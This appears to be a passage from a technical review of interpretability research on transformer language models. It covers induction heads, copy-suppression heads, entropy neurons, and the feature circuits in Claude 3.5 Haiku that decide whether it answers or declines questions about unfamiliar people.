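In all of these cases, the head that copies the answer is distinct from the signal that determines where it attends. The copying head reappeared in Chinchilla, where it was found with the same methods as in GPT-2, and in Haiku, where it was found with different ones. The signal varies between models. In GPT-2 small it is mainly the position where the repeated name first appeared. In Chinchilla it is partly a position in a list and partly a particular letter. In Haiku it is a match between features that represent meanings, such as "correct answer" and "a multiple-choice answer is due".

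The studies used different tasks and tools, so their results don't establish that larger models select by meaning and small ones by position. A model can solve an IOI sentence without knowing anything about Mary or John, because noticing which name repeats is enough and the signal only needs to carry a position, but it can't answer a question about the Second World War that way. Patching and compression can show that a query carries information about position, but researchers have to guess what the query means, whereas QK attribution gives readable labels for each feature. GPT-2 small might have looked more like Haiku if researchers had examined its name movers with features from the start.

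The clearest comparison would be to trace the IOI sentence in a production model with QK attributions. If the query at the last word contained features for "the subject of this sentence" or "the person already mentioned twice", the model would be selecting the name by meaning, even though the task doesn't require it. If the query mainly specified a position, the GPT-2 account would also hold in the larger model.

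Kamath and colleagues did not include the IOI sentence among their Haiku examples. The closest earlier work they cite combined QK attributions for important IOI heads with transcoder graphs, but it took its list of heads from Wang and colleagues' hand analysis of GPT-2 small. In their July 2025 review of related work, Kamath and colleagues mention no attribution graph of the IOI sentence on a production model, though one may have appeared since then. In 2026, Chen and colleagues ran IOI tests on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but at that size they measured the contribution of input words without tracing features or naming heads. Any explanation of how a production model finds the indirect object is therefore inferred from multiple-choice questions and antonyms, and direct evidence would require a graph of the IOI sentence on such a model.

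## How models continue a pattern seen earlier in the text

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small uses induction heads to detect that a name has appeared before. In ordinary text, these heads continue repetitions more generally. Once a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally", they make "Sally" more likely after the next "Aunt". Anthropic has traced this behaviour in Haiku with QK attributions, so the small-model account of induction can be compared directly with a production model, unlike the account of the IOI sentence.

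### Marking, matching and copying

Take the five unrelated words "lamp river seven coat lamp". Anyone who noticed the repetition would guess "river" next. A transformer can make the same guess with two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head attends from each word to the one before it and writes that word's identity into the current position, as a kind of mark:

| Position | Word | Mark |
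|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none |
| 2 | river | comes after "lamp" |
| 3 | seven | comes after "river" |
| 4 | coat | comes after "seven" |
| 5 | lamp | comes after "coat" |

In a later layer, an induction head at position 5 builds its query from the word "lamp" and its keys from the marks. The best match is position 2, where the word is "river" but the mark contains "lamp". The head attends there, and its OV circuit copies "river" to the output.

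The unusual part is the key. An ordinary copying head compares the word at its own position i with the word at an earlier position j. An induction head compares the word at i with the word at j − 1:

score(i → j) is high when word(i) = word(j − 1)

Induction needs at least two attention layers, because position j holds no information about the token at j − 1 until a head in an earlier layer writes it there.

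Elhage and colleagues, who introduced the division into QK and OV circuits, worked out this mechanism in 2021 from the weights of a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Many of the same researchers then looked for it in larger models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also reports evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. In this version, an earlier head attends from the second "lamp" to the first and brings back its position, 1. The induction head moves that position forward by one and attends to 2, so the shift happens in the query instead of the key. This works only in models that add position information to the residual stream. GPT-2 does this, but Olsson and colleagues' own models do not.

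### Evidence from two layers to forty

Researchers could no longer read the mechanism from the weights once models had MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior. They showed each model a sequence of random tokens twice. A head counted as an induction head if it attended from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence, and raised the probability of that token. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to some plausible next word.

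They applied this test at many points in the training of 34 models, which ranged from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They also measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and used this gap as a measure of in-context learning, or improvement from reading more of the text. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which means the models gave the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change happened in ordinary one-layer models.

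Induction heads and in-context learning appeared together during training, but this does not show that one caused the other, especially since nearly all of these models had seen the same training text in the same order. To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it. This gave a single layer the information that a previous-token head normally supplies. One-layer models then developed the in-context learning that only deeper models had shown, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before.

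"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gets its strongest evidence from ablations of small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The paper reports no ablations of its largest models, because the compute needed to test every head grows with about the 4/3 power of the parameter count. Testing a model a thousand times larger takes about ten thousand times as much compute. The paper rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium" and correlational. It also suggests a rival explanation, that larger models have room for combinations of heads that small models don't, and that these could form during the same period of training and account for more of the improvement than induction heads do.

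### Counting induction heads in newer models

Later ablations covered somewhat larger models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads in open models with up to a billion parameters, and in one mixture-of-experts model that has seven billion but uses about one billion for each token. The test sequences were 256 tokens long and contained one random pair, A B, surrounded by filler. Each sequence ended with A, so the right continuation was B.

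The search had three stages. Xu first ranked heads by how much their outputs varied across inputs during training, since a head that always attends to the same place writes nearly the same thing every time. Xu then kept the heads that attended from the final A to the earlier B at least 50 times as strongly as to other positions. Finally, Xu removed these heads together and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads in the same layers. In the billion-parameter models, general-purpose heads from the earliest layers ranked highest, so the ranking helped little and Xu applied the attention test to every head.

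| Model | Attention heads | Induction heads found | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 144 | 3–6 | 16.1% | 0.85% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% |
| OLMoE, 1B of 7B active | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0% |

The 124M model has the same architecture as GPT-2 small but was trained on newer web text, so it is not the model that Wang and colleagues traced. Three of the six heads that Xu removed from the 124M model were previous-token heads.

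Removing random heads from the same layers did not lower accuracy in Pythia 1B or OLMo 1B, so the accuracy loss in those models was specific to removing the induction heads. The evidence is weaker for OLMoE, where removing random heads cut accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%.

Xu concludes that a small circuit of 3 to 11 heads performs induction and that its size grows more slowly than the number of heads in the model. The table gives this conclusion only limited support. Pythia 1B has eight times as many parameters as the 124M model but fewer heads, and the model with the most heads also had the largest circuit. The count also depends on the cutoff. Lowering it from 50 to 10 raised Pythia 1B's count from three heads to eleven, and removing all eleven brought accuracy to zero. In OLMo 1B, removing only two heads brought accuracy nearly to zero. The cutoff does not correspond to a fixed share of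 attention either. Xu's formula would cap the ratio at about 255 on sequences of this length, but some heads have ratios in the tens of thousands, so the calculation must have used a different baseline.

The low accuracies also call for caution, because a model that gets 1% of these sequences right barely performs the task, and the experiment therefore tests a weak behaviour. In one control, Xu removed eleven random heads from Pythia 1B and accuracy rose from about 4% to 36%. Across eight more random draws, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%. Xu could not find the cause, but some of the other heads may suppress induction on these sequences. If so, the intact model's accuracy understates what its induction heads can do.

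Xu also tested whether induction depends on previous-token heads. Removing the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.3% in OLMoE. The Pythia 1B result is the cleanest because its previous-token heads and induction heads don't overlap, whereas those in the other models partly do. The controls are less convincing because their figures are identical to the control figures for removing smaller sets of induction heads, so Xu may not have drawn a new random control for this experiment. Removing eight heads, mostly from early layers, could also damage much more than induction.

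### The connection in GPT-2's weights

An independent check on the link between the two heads comes from GPT-2 small itself. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a different Wang from the lead author of the IOI study, scored every possible connection between components using only the model's weights. If W is the matrix through which one head writes to the residual stream and R is the matrix through which a later head reads its keys, the score is

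C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is zero when the later head can't read anything that the earlier one writes. For matrices with random relative orientation, C² averages 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream, which is 768 in GPT-2 small.

These scores don't depend on any task, but they still revealed the induction circuit. A separate test on repeated text had identified five induction heads, and for all five, the earlier head with the strongest connection to their keys was the same previous-token head in layer 4. GPT-2 small's weights therefore support the version of induction that shifts the keys, though the model may also use positions. The scores describe connections that the weights permit, so they can't show which ones the model uses on a given text.

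Wang then ran an ablation on GPT-2 small. Each prompt was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and Wang measured how much more accurately the model predicted the copy than the original. Removing the five clearest induction heads eliminated 60.8% of this advantage. All five belonged to a community of 30 heads, grouped by the strength of their connections, and removing the whole community eliminated 94.7%. Removing random sets of 30 heads from the same layers eliminated a median of 1.9%. Much of the copying that survives the loss of the five induction heads depends on heads that do little when removed one at a time.

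This seems at odds with Xu's much smaller circuits, but the two experiments used different measures, and their models had different training data. Xu counted how often the model's top guess was right, which can drop to zero while the right token is still more probable than it would otherwise be. The map measures any gain in probability, so it also picks up weak contributions.

Wang also reports that deleting two directions from the residual stream removed 82–96% of the copying advantage in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. That would suggest that models of different sizes share a channel for induction, but the deletion also did much other damage. In the three Pythia models, the loss on ordinary text rose by at least 8.1 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so these models could hardly predict text afterwards. In GPT-2 small the loss rose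 by 1.6 nats, so that result is more informative about induction in particular.

### "Aunt Sally" in Haiku

Xu, like Olsson and colleagues, used random tokens to identify induction heads, since only exact repetition can help a model predict the next token in such text. Kamath and colleagues used an ordinary sentence. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the two-head account predicts that Haiku marks the first "Sally" as coming after "Aunt", and that a later head at the second "Aunt" finds that mark.

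Haiku also marks a token with information about the token before it. Many edges in the graph run from "Aunt" features on the first "Aunt" to features on "Sally" that represent the previous token being "Aunt". One group of heads carried nearly all the strong edges. In the QK attributions for these heads, the attention score came mostly from a match between "first name" features on "Sally" and features on "Aunt" for a title that precedes a name, which are also active on words such as "Mr.". This was surprising because a previous-token head in the standard account attends to the preceding token whatever it is, while the Haiku heads seem to attend to "Aunt" at least partly because it is a title.

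This difference might come from the method. QK attribution can only attribute attention scores to information in the residual stream. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys inside each head according to their positions, so position affects the attention score without appearing as a feature. Kamath and colleagues point this out. If Haiku uses such a scheme, a head that attends to the previous token mainly because of its position could still look, in the attributions, like a head that matches names with titles.

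Position must also matter, because the feature match alone would often fail. In "Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob", both titles precede names. If "Bob" attended to titles without regard to distance, it would pick up "Aunt" as readily as "Uncle", and Haiku would mark Bob as an aunt. Kamath and colleagues expect a name to attend to the most recent title, but they leave the role of position to future work.

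For the second step, Kamath and colleagues traced the inputs to the "say Sally" features and the "Sally" logit at the second "Aunt". A small set of heads carries the information there from the first "Sally". Their attention scores combined a preference for names of any kind with one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers scaled down the aunt-or-uncle features in these heads, Haiku offered generic aunt names. They had to do this in 3–10% of the model's heads, which they attribute to other heads taking over when the steered ones stopped attending.

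The generic names show that Haiku still treated the next word as the name of an aunt, so it had not lost the meaning of the sentence. The intervention also left the heads' OV circuits alone, so "Sally" was still available to copy, but the heads no longer attended to it. The two-head account predicts this failure if the mark has been erased.

The account doesn't predict how broad the mark is. A literal mark would record that "Sally" came after "Aunt" and would not match "Uncle", but the Haiku feature covers the names of aunts and uncles. A prompt that introduced both an aunt and an uncle and then repeated "Aunt" would test how far this breadth affects the answer. If the category alone determined where the heads attend, the uncle's name would compete with the aunt's.

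### "Aunt Mary Sue"

A second prompt separates the literal match from the match by meaning. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Here the query comes from the second "Mary" and the relevant key is on "Sue". In the QK attributions, two of the four possible pairings were strong:

| Feature at the second "Mary" | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
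|---|---|---|
| the word "Mary" | strong | not strong |
| name of aunt or uncle | not strong | strong |

The top row shows textbook induction, in which the current word matches a mark that records the previous word. The bottom row matches one member of a category with another, so no word would need to repeat.

The weak pairings show that the heads make at least two independent comparisons. If they made only one, each score in the table would be the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, rᵢ × cⱼ. The two strong scores would then require r₁, r₂, c₁ and c₂ all to be well away from zero, which would make the other two scores substantial as well. Those scores are weak, so the table has a rank of at least two.

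Kamath and colleagues call even this picture a "dramatic oversimplification". Other pairings also contributed, including one between a constant term in the query and name features in the keys, which makes these heads tend to attend to names by default. The researchers do not describe an experiment on this prompt that removed one match and kept the other, so it is unclear whether either match alone would be enough to produce "Sue".

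### Copying words and copying meanings

Before the Haiku work, Olsson and colleagues suggested in 2022 that induction heads in large models also match by meaning, completing patterns of the form [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* only resembles A and B\* only resembles B. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head was given the same text in English, French and German, and attended from each word to the earlier translation of the word that came next. Another handled lists in which each line followed one of four templates and ended with the template's number. At the colon after "January bird", it attended mostly to the line with "April fish" rather than the one with "grey bird", even though the latter repeated the word "bird". Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

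These heads also passed the test with repeated random tokens, so Olsson and colleagues treated literal and abstract copying as two uses of the same heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) instead distinguishes token induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words and attend to the last token of a multi-token word. Concept heads are responsible for tasks such as translating a word, while token heads are needed to copy nonsense strings. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of head operate independently, because when they ablated the token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

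The 2022 scores partly reconcile these views. The translation head scored 0.85 on matching, higher than the 0.75 of a head that copies literally, but only 0.20 on copying, compared with 0.89 for the literal head. On random tokens, it attended to the right position but did little to raise the probability of the token there. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers process its output further. Such a head fits Feucht and colleagues' concept route better than the token route, even though it met the 2022 definition of an induction head.

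On the aunt prompts, literal and meaning-based matches for "Mary Sue" contributed to the same attention scores in Haiku, whereas Feucht and colleagues assign the two kinds of copying to different heads. Kamath and colleagues examined heads on one prompt at a time, so a head that combines both matches there may still rely mostly on one of them over a wider range of text. The two studies also examine different steps. QK attributions describe why a head attends where it does, while the difference between repeating and paraphrasing depends on what the head then copies.

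### What the literal account left out

The sequence of marking, matching and copying recurs from two-layer models to Haiku. Haiku uses the same steps as the earlier models. Its components match theirs only partially, because Kamath and colleagues could assign each step to a limited set of heads. The evidence for Haiku comes from two short prompts, both about aunts, so it shows that a production model can use this sequence but not how much of its in-context learning relies on it.

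Induction heads in Haiku compare more than the literal account describes. The mark they match can describe a kind of thing as well as a preceding word, and a single attention score can add up several comparisons. Some of this contrast with small models probably comes from the way researchers tested them. Repeated random tokens have no meaning to match, so a head that also matched by meaning would look purely literal on them. The translation head would have looked literal too if Olsson and colleagues had stopped at the random-token test. GPT-2 small's induction heads may likewise match more than exact words. Running the aunt prompts and QK attributions on GPT-2 small would test this, and testing Haiku on random tokens would show how well its heads work when they can only match exact words.

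## Components that suppress an answer

Researchers use the word "suppression" for three ways a component can make an answer less likely. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, "John", so that they don't copy it. A component can also lower a token's logit by writing directly to the output. Finally, one feature can reduce another's activation, and therefore its downstream effects. Because these operations act on different parts of the model, finding one of them in Haiku is not evidence for the other two.

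### Negative name movers

While looking for the name movers in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the correct name's logit on ordinary IOI sentences, one in the eleventh layer and one in the twelfth. Patching the name movers weakened the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", but patching these two heads strengthened it. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the sign of their OV matrix was flipped, the attended name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

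Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative name movers "hedge". Models are trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next. Lowering the probability of a correct token from 90% to 80% adds only 0.12 to the loss, while raising it from 1% to 10% reduces the loss by 2.3. A model that is sometimes confidently wrong can therefore lower its average loss by being slightly less confident in general. Wang and colleagues proposed this for only two heads on one kind of sentence, and they didn't test it.

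### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of the two heads on ordinary web text. They call it L10H7, for head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. They argue that it has one main role across everything GPT-2 small reads, which they describe in three steps:

1. Earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict another "love".
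2. The head's query at "and" contains this prediction. It matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV circuit lowers the logit of the token it attends to. "Love" becomes less likely, which leaves more probability for "war".

The negative name movers fit this account, which doesn't depend on the tokens being names. In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The account also covers heads that Olsson and colleagues had noticed in large models. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token, as induction heads do, but then lower the probability of the token that followed it. L10H7 had the highest score of any head in GPT-2 small on both a test for this behaviour and the test for copy suppression in IOI sentences.

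To test whether the three steps occur in practice, McDougall and colleagues examined the 5% of completions where the head made the most difference, which accounted for half of its reduction in loss. They read off what the model was already predicting by applying the matrix that produces the logits to the head's input. In 80% of the sampled cases, a single token from the text was among the model's ten most confident predictions at that point, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In one example, the model was about to repeat "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head made "passwords" more likely by suppressing "Adobe".

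They then tested the steps using only the weights. For the OV circuit, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a given token. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. For the QK circuit, they built a query from the prediction of one token alone and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The predicted token's own key was the best match in 95.7% of cases. A head that only looks for repeats of the current word might produce the same result, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them. They ruled this out by building the query from the current word instead, which gave a much weaker match.

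How much of the head's behaviour does this explain? To find out, they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. Of each vector the head moves, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from, and they kept vectors only from the 5% of tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They scored the result as

effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed)

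The score is based on the average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) from the model's normal output. A head that only did copy suppression would score 100%. Head L10H7 scored 76.9% overall, and 88.1% on the 1% of completions where removing it changed the output most.

The score measures the head's effect once it attends to a token, and is less informative about why it attends there. The test uses the head's real attention to the tokens that the test keeps. A stricter version, which kept only the part of the query that encodes predicted tokens, recovered less of the head's effect. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when the head activates or how strongly. On IOI sentences, they also found that the name movers influence the negative heads only partly through the prediction of the name, so the query contains something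 else that they have not identified.

### When suppressing heads form

McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head in GPT-2 medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three that suppress the correct name most strongly in IOI sentences. The researchers also found weaker instances in Pythia models, but they didn't work out the mechanism in either family.

The paper also offers three theories of why training produces such heads. The heads might reduce overconfidence, as in the hedging idea. They might correct early heads that learned to copy words indiscriminately, since most words become more likely once a text has used them. Or they might compensate for a side effect of sharing one matrix between input and output, which tends to make a model predict the current word again. The paper's measurements of calibration, meaning how well a model's stated probabilities match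 its accuracy, are inconclusive. Its chart shows L10H7 reducing overconfidence, but it also reports that removing the head turns an overconfident model into an under-confident one, which would mean the head increases confidence.

They proposed testing the second theory on models partway through training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, have since done something close to this, using the IOI task and Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Early in training, the models prefer the wrong, repeated name. The 160-million-parameter model did worst 2,000 steps into a run of 143,000, when it ranked the right name above the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text kept falling. The nine other runs they examined at this size, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all fell below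 50% too.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the error to a group of heads that copy the repeated name. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the model's preference shifted towards the correct name. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads wrote the new name instead, which confirms that they copy. In the fully trained model, another head lowers the logit of the repeated name. When the model's performance was worst, this head put less than 1% of its attention on the repeated name and barely affected its logit. Its attention to the name and its effect on the logit both grew as the model recovered. Transplanting the head's final weights into the early model produced 35 to 68% of the total improvement, depending on model size.

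In these runs, copying came first and suppression followed, as the second theory predicts. The other two theories fit less well. Pythia doesn't share its input and output matrices, so compensating for a shared matrix can't explain its suppressing head. Overconfidence is also an unlikely cause on these prompts, because the early model gave the wrong name an average probability of only 2.4%. But IOI sentences are a tiny part of the training data, so the head may have formed because of its effect on other text.

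Pythia's suppressing head lowers the wrong name, while GPT-2's negative name movers lower the right one. Both could still be lowering whatever name the model is about to copy, since the two models have different copying heads and may be about to copy different names. The Pythia experiments show which name the head lowers, but not whether it reads the model's prediction, as L10H7 does. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a toy model in which a head suppresses a copied token without reading the prediction, because it works in parallel with the copying head. That head slightly increases the model's confidence, whereas L10H7 makes the output less certain.

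### "Austin" and "rabbit" in Haiku

In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often saw late-layer features that seem to suppress the model's own answer. Such a feature typically activates just before a certain token but has a strong negative weight to that token's logit. For example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph for this prompt contains "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin", and a feature that lowers it where "Austin" is the likely next token. A similar feature for "rabbit" appeared when Haiku wrote a couplet ending with that word.

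Under the heading "Confidence reduction features?", Lindsey and colleagues write that they suspect these features regulate how confident the model is, but they don't know exactly what the features do, why they are so common, or why they are prominent only in late layers. The "rabbit" feature makes their role less clear because it also raises the logits of "ra" and "bit", which are fragments of the same word. The feature might move probability from one way of spelling "rabbit" to another without making the model less committed to the word, in which case "confidence reduction" would be the wrong label for it.

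The features resemble L10H7 in lowering the logit of a token the model is already about to produce. But L10H7 can only suppress a token that appears earlier in the text, because it works by attending to that earlier occurrence. Neither "Austin" nor "rabbit" appears earlier in its prompt, so copy suppression can't explain either example.

The transcoder could in principle have produced these features. It is trained to reproduce the MLP output, so if several "say Austin" features together overshoot that output, it could learn a negative feature to correct them, whether or not the model makes such a correction. However, McDougall and colleagues cite two studies that found suppressing neurons without using a transcoder, and Lindsey and colleagues cite related results on neurons. MLP layers therefore contain units that lower particular logits, although this doesn't show that Haiku's features correspond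 to them one for one.

### Neurons that lower confidence in every token

Some neurons make a model less confident without lowering any particular token's logit. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's final layer with unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training normally shrinks weights that serve no purpose, so these neurons probably affected the output in some other way.

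That way is layer normalisation, the rescaling of the residual stream before the final matrix turns it into logits. Leaving out some details, if x is the residual stream, s is its standard deviation and W is the final matrix, then

logits = Wx / s

In GPT-2 small, x has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen of the directions in this space have almost no effect on Wx. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively along these directions. Their output n therefore leaves the numerator nearly unchanged but makes the residual stream longer, so s grows to s′:

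W(x + n) / s′ ≈ Wx / s′

Every logit shrinks by the same factor, so the probabilities become more even while the ranking of tokens stays the same. A feature that pushes against a single token also lowers confidence, but it can change the ranking. With invented logits of 4, 2 and 0 for three candidate answers, the probabilities after softmax are:

| Change to the logits | "Austin" | "Houston" | "Dallas" |
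|---|---|---|---|
| none (4, 2, 0) | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| all halved (2, 1, 0) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| "Austin" lowered by 1 (3, 2, 0) | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| "Austin" lowered by 3 (1, 2, 0) | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, first letting the layer-normalisation scale s adjust, then holding it at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, much of the effect disappeared when s was held constant. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this more directly by comparing GPT-2 medium with a version fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation. In the original model, ablating the three strongest of these neurons lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss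 by only 0.1%. In the version without layer normalisation, the same ablation had no effect on either.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons move the output toward or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible fallback when a model is unsure. One such neuron in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model raises the logits of rare tokens and lowers those of common ones, yet it brings the output closer to the overall frequencies, probably because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

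Entropy neurons also respond to copying. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which induction heads make easy to predict. During the copy, the activity of several entropy neurons changed substantially. Holding one of them at its average from before the copy reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%, so this neuron had been lowering the model's confidence in the repetition. The neuron's activity dropped when they forced the strongest induction head to attend to the first token instead, and dropped further when they did the same to two more induction heads. GPT-2 small therefore has at least two ways of suppressing copying. L10H7 lowers the logit of the token that the model is about to copy, while entropy neurons scale down all the logits. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) builds on this link by examining whether entropy neurons regulate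 copying more generally, when a text contradicts what the model learned in training.

Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in several model families besides GPT-2, in models as large as LLaMA 2 7B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions further trained to follow instructions, and finds that largely the same neurons play this role in both. Entropy neurons therefore can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence, but they evidently survive the kind of training that turns a base model into a product. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that this research covers the calibration of a model's output, not how the model judges its confidence while answering.

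Attribution graphs can't show whether Haiku has entropy neurons, because the method fixes the denominators of layer normalisation. When Stolfo and colleagues did the same in their second measurement, much of these neurons' effect vanished. The absence of entropy neurons from the published graphs is therefore expected even if Haiku relies on them heavily.

### The "can't answer" circuit

The best-documented suppression in Haiku is one group of features inhibiting another, in a circuit that determines whether the model attempts an answer. Lindsey and colleagues made up the name Michael Batkin. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku guesses pickleball, because it learned to produce plausible text. When they used an assistant conversation format to ask which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a sports figure of that name.

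"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the first word of Claude 3.5 Haiku's apology when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. In the graph, features related to sport push the model to name one, but a parallel group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features are active when the assistant lacks information or questions the premise of a request. Features that fire on almost any conversation with an assistant activate them directly, so the refusal seems to be on by default. "Unfamiliar name" features also activate them. The "unfamiliar name" features receive input from the words "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names, so treating a name as unfamiliar also looks like a default.

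But Haiku does answer when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for that prompt and traced the inputs to the same "can't answer" features, which were all inactive or weaker than before. Features specific to Michael Jordan activated features for known entities and for questions with known answers, and these inhibited the "can't answer" features.

Interventions in both directions supported this account. Turning up the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku stop apologising and name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Turning down the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

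The same circuit may explain one of Haiku's errors. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Haiku study, it declined to answer. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the "known" features from the Jordan graph were active, though more weakly. They were apparently active enough to inhibit the refusal, although Haiku couldn't recall a paper. When Lindsey and colleagues turned these features down far enough, the "can't answer" features became stronger and Haiku eventually declined. On the Batson prompt, turning the "known" features up made it invent an answer. The features evidently respond to whether a name is familiar, which is a useful but imperfect sign that the model can answer a question about that person.

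Turning up the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal, although it should have if unfamiliar names drive the refusal. The "known answer" features may still have been active and inhibiting the refusal, but the published experiment doesn't show whether this is the reason or the account is wrong. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

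The central idea has independent support. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and showed that these features influence whether a model treats itself as able to answer. The Haiku graphs also show how such features connect to a default refusal. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders found similar features by different routes, so the features are unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

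### English by double inhibition

Haiku's choice of output language also involves a default, which is English. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the "say large" features were mostly the same in all three languages. These shared features often had stronger direct effects on "large" and "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. Answers in those languages depended more on features that promote specific words in a specific language.

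In each prompt, the answer followed an opening quotation mark, where Haiku has features that track the language of the quotation. The English version of these features had a weak and mixed direct effect on the English "say large" features. Its strongest negative connection was to a feature that promotes words for "large" in Romance languages, such as French, and suppresses them in other languages, especially English. The English quotation feature therefore promotes English words for "large" indirectly, by suppressing a feature that suppresses them, which is called double inhibition.

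Lindsey and colleagues changed the output language by replacing the early language features from one prompt with those from another. This shows that the features control the language, but not that they do so through the two inhibitory steps. The evidence for double inhibition comes from connections in the graphs. Testing it would require restoring the suppressed feature on an English prompt and checking whether the English answer becomes less likely.

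### Why suppressive edges go missing

Because attribution graphs leave out inactive features, a feature that others have suppressed completely does not appear. The "can't answer" circuit illustrates the problem. Suppose one "can't answer" feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 2, with the invented inputs below:

| Input from | Batkin prompt | Jordan prompt |
|---|---|---|
| features for a conversation with an assistant | +6 | +6 |
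| "unfamiliar name" features | +3 | 0 |
| "known answer" and "known entity" features | 0 | −5 |
| total | 9 | 1 |
| in the graph? | yes | no |

Neither graph contains the inhibitory edge. On the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" feature is active but the features that inhibit it are not. On the Jordan prompt, the inhibiting features are active and suppress the "can't answer" feature completely, so the graph omits it and every edge into it. A single prompt's graph shows an inhibitory edge only when the inhibition is incomplete. To find this edge, the researcher must identify the "can't answer" feature in the Batkin graph, add it by hand to the Jordan graph, and trace its inputs there.

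Choosing the second prompt therefore requires a hypothesis. Batkin and Jordan make a good pair because they differ in one obvious respect. For an ordinary answer, it's often unclear which alternative to compare it with, since tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt and most are irrelevant to the answer. Anthropic's researchers have suggested ablating the active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones switch on.

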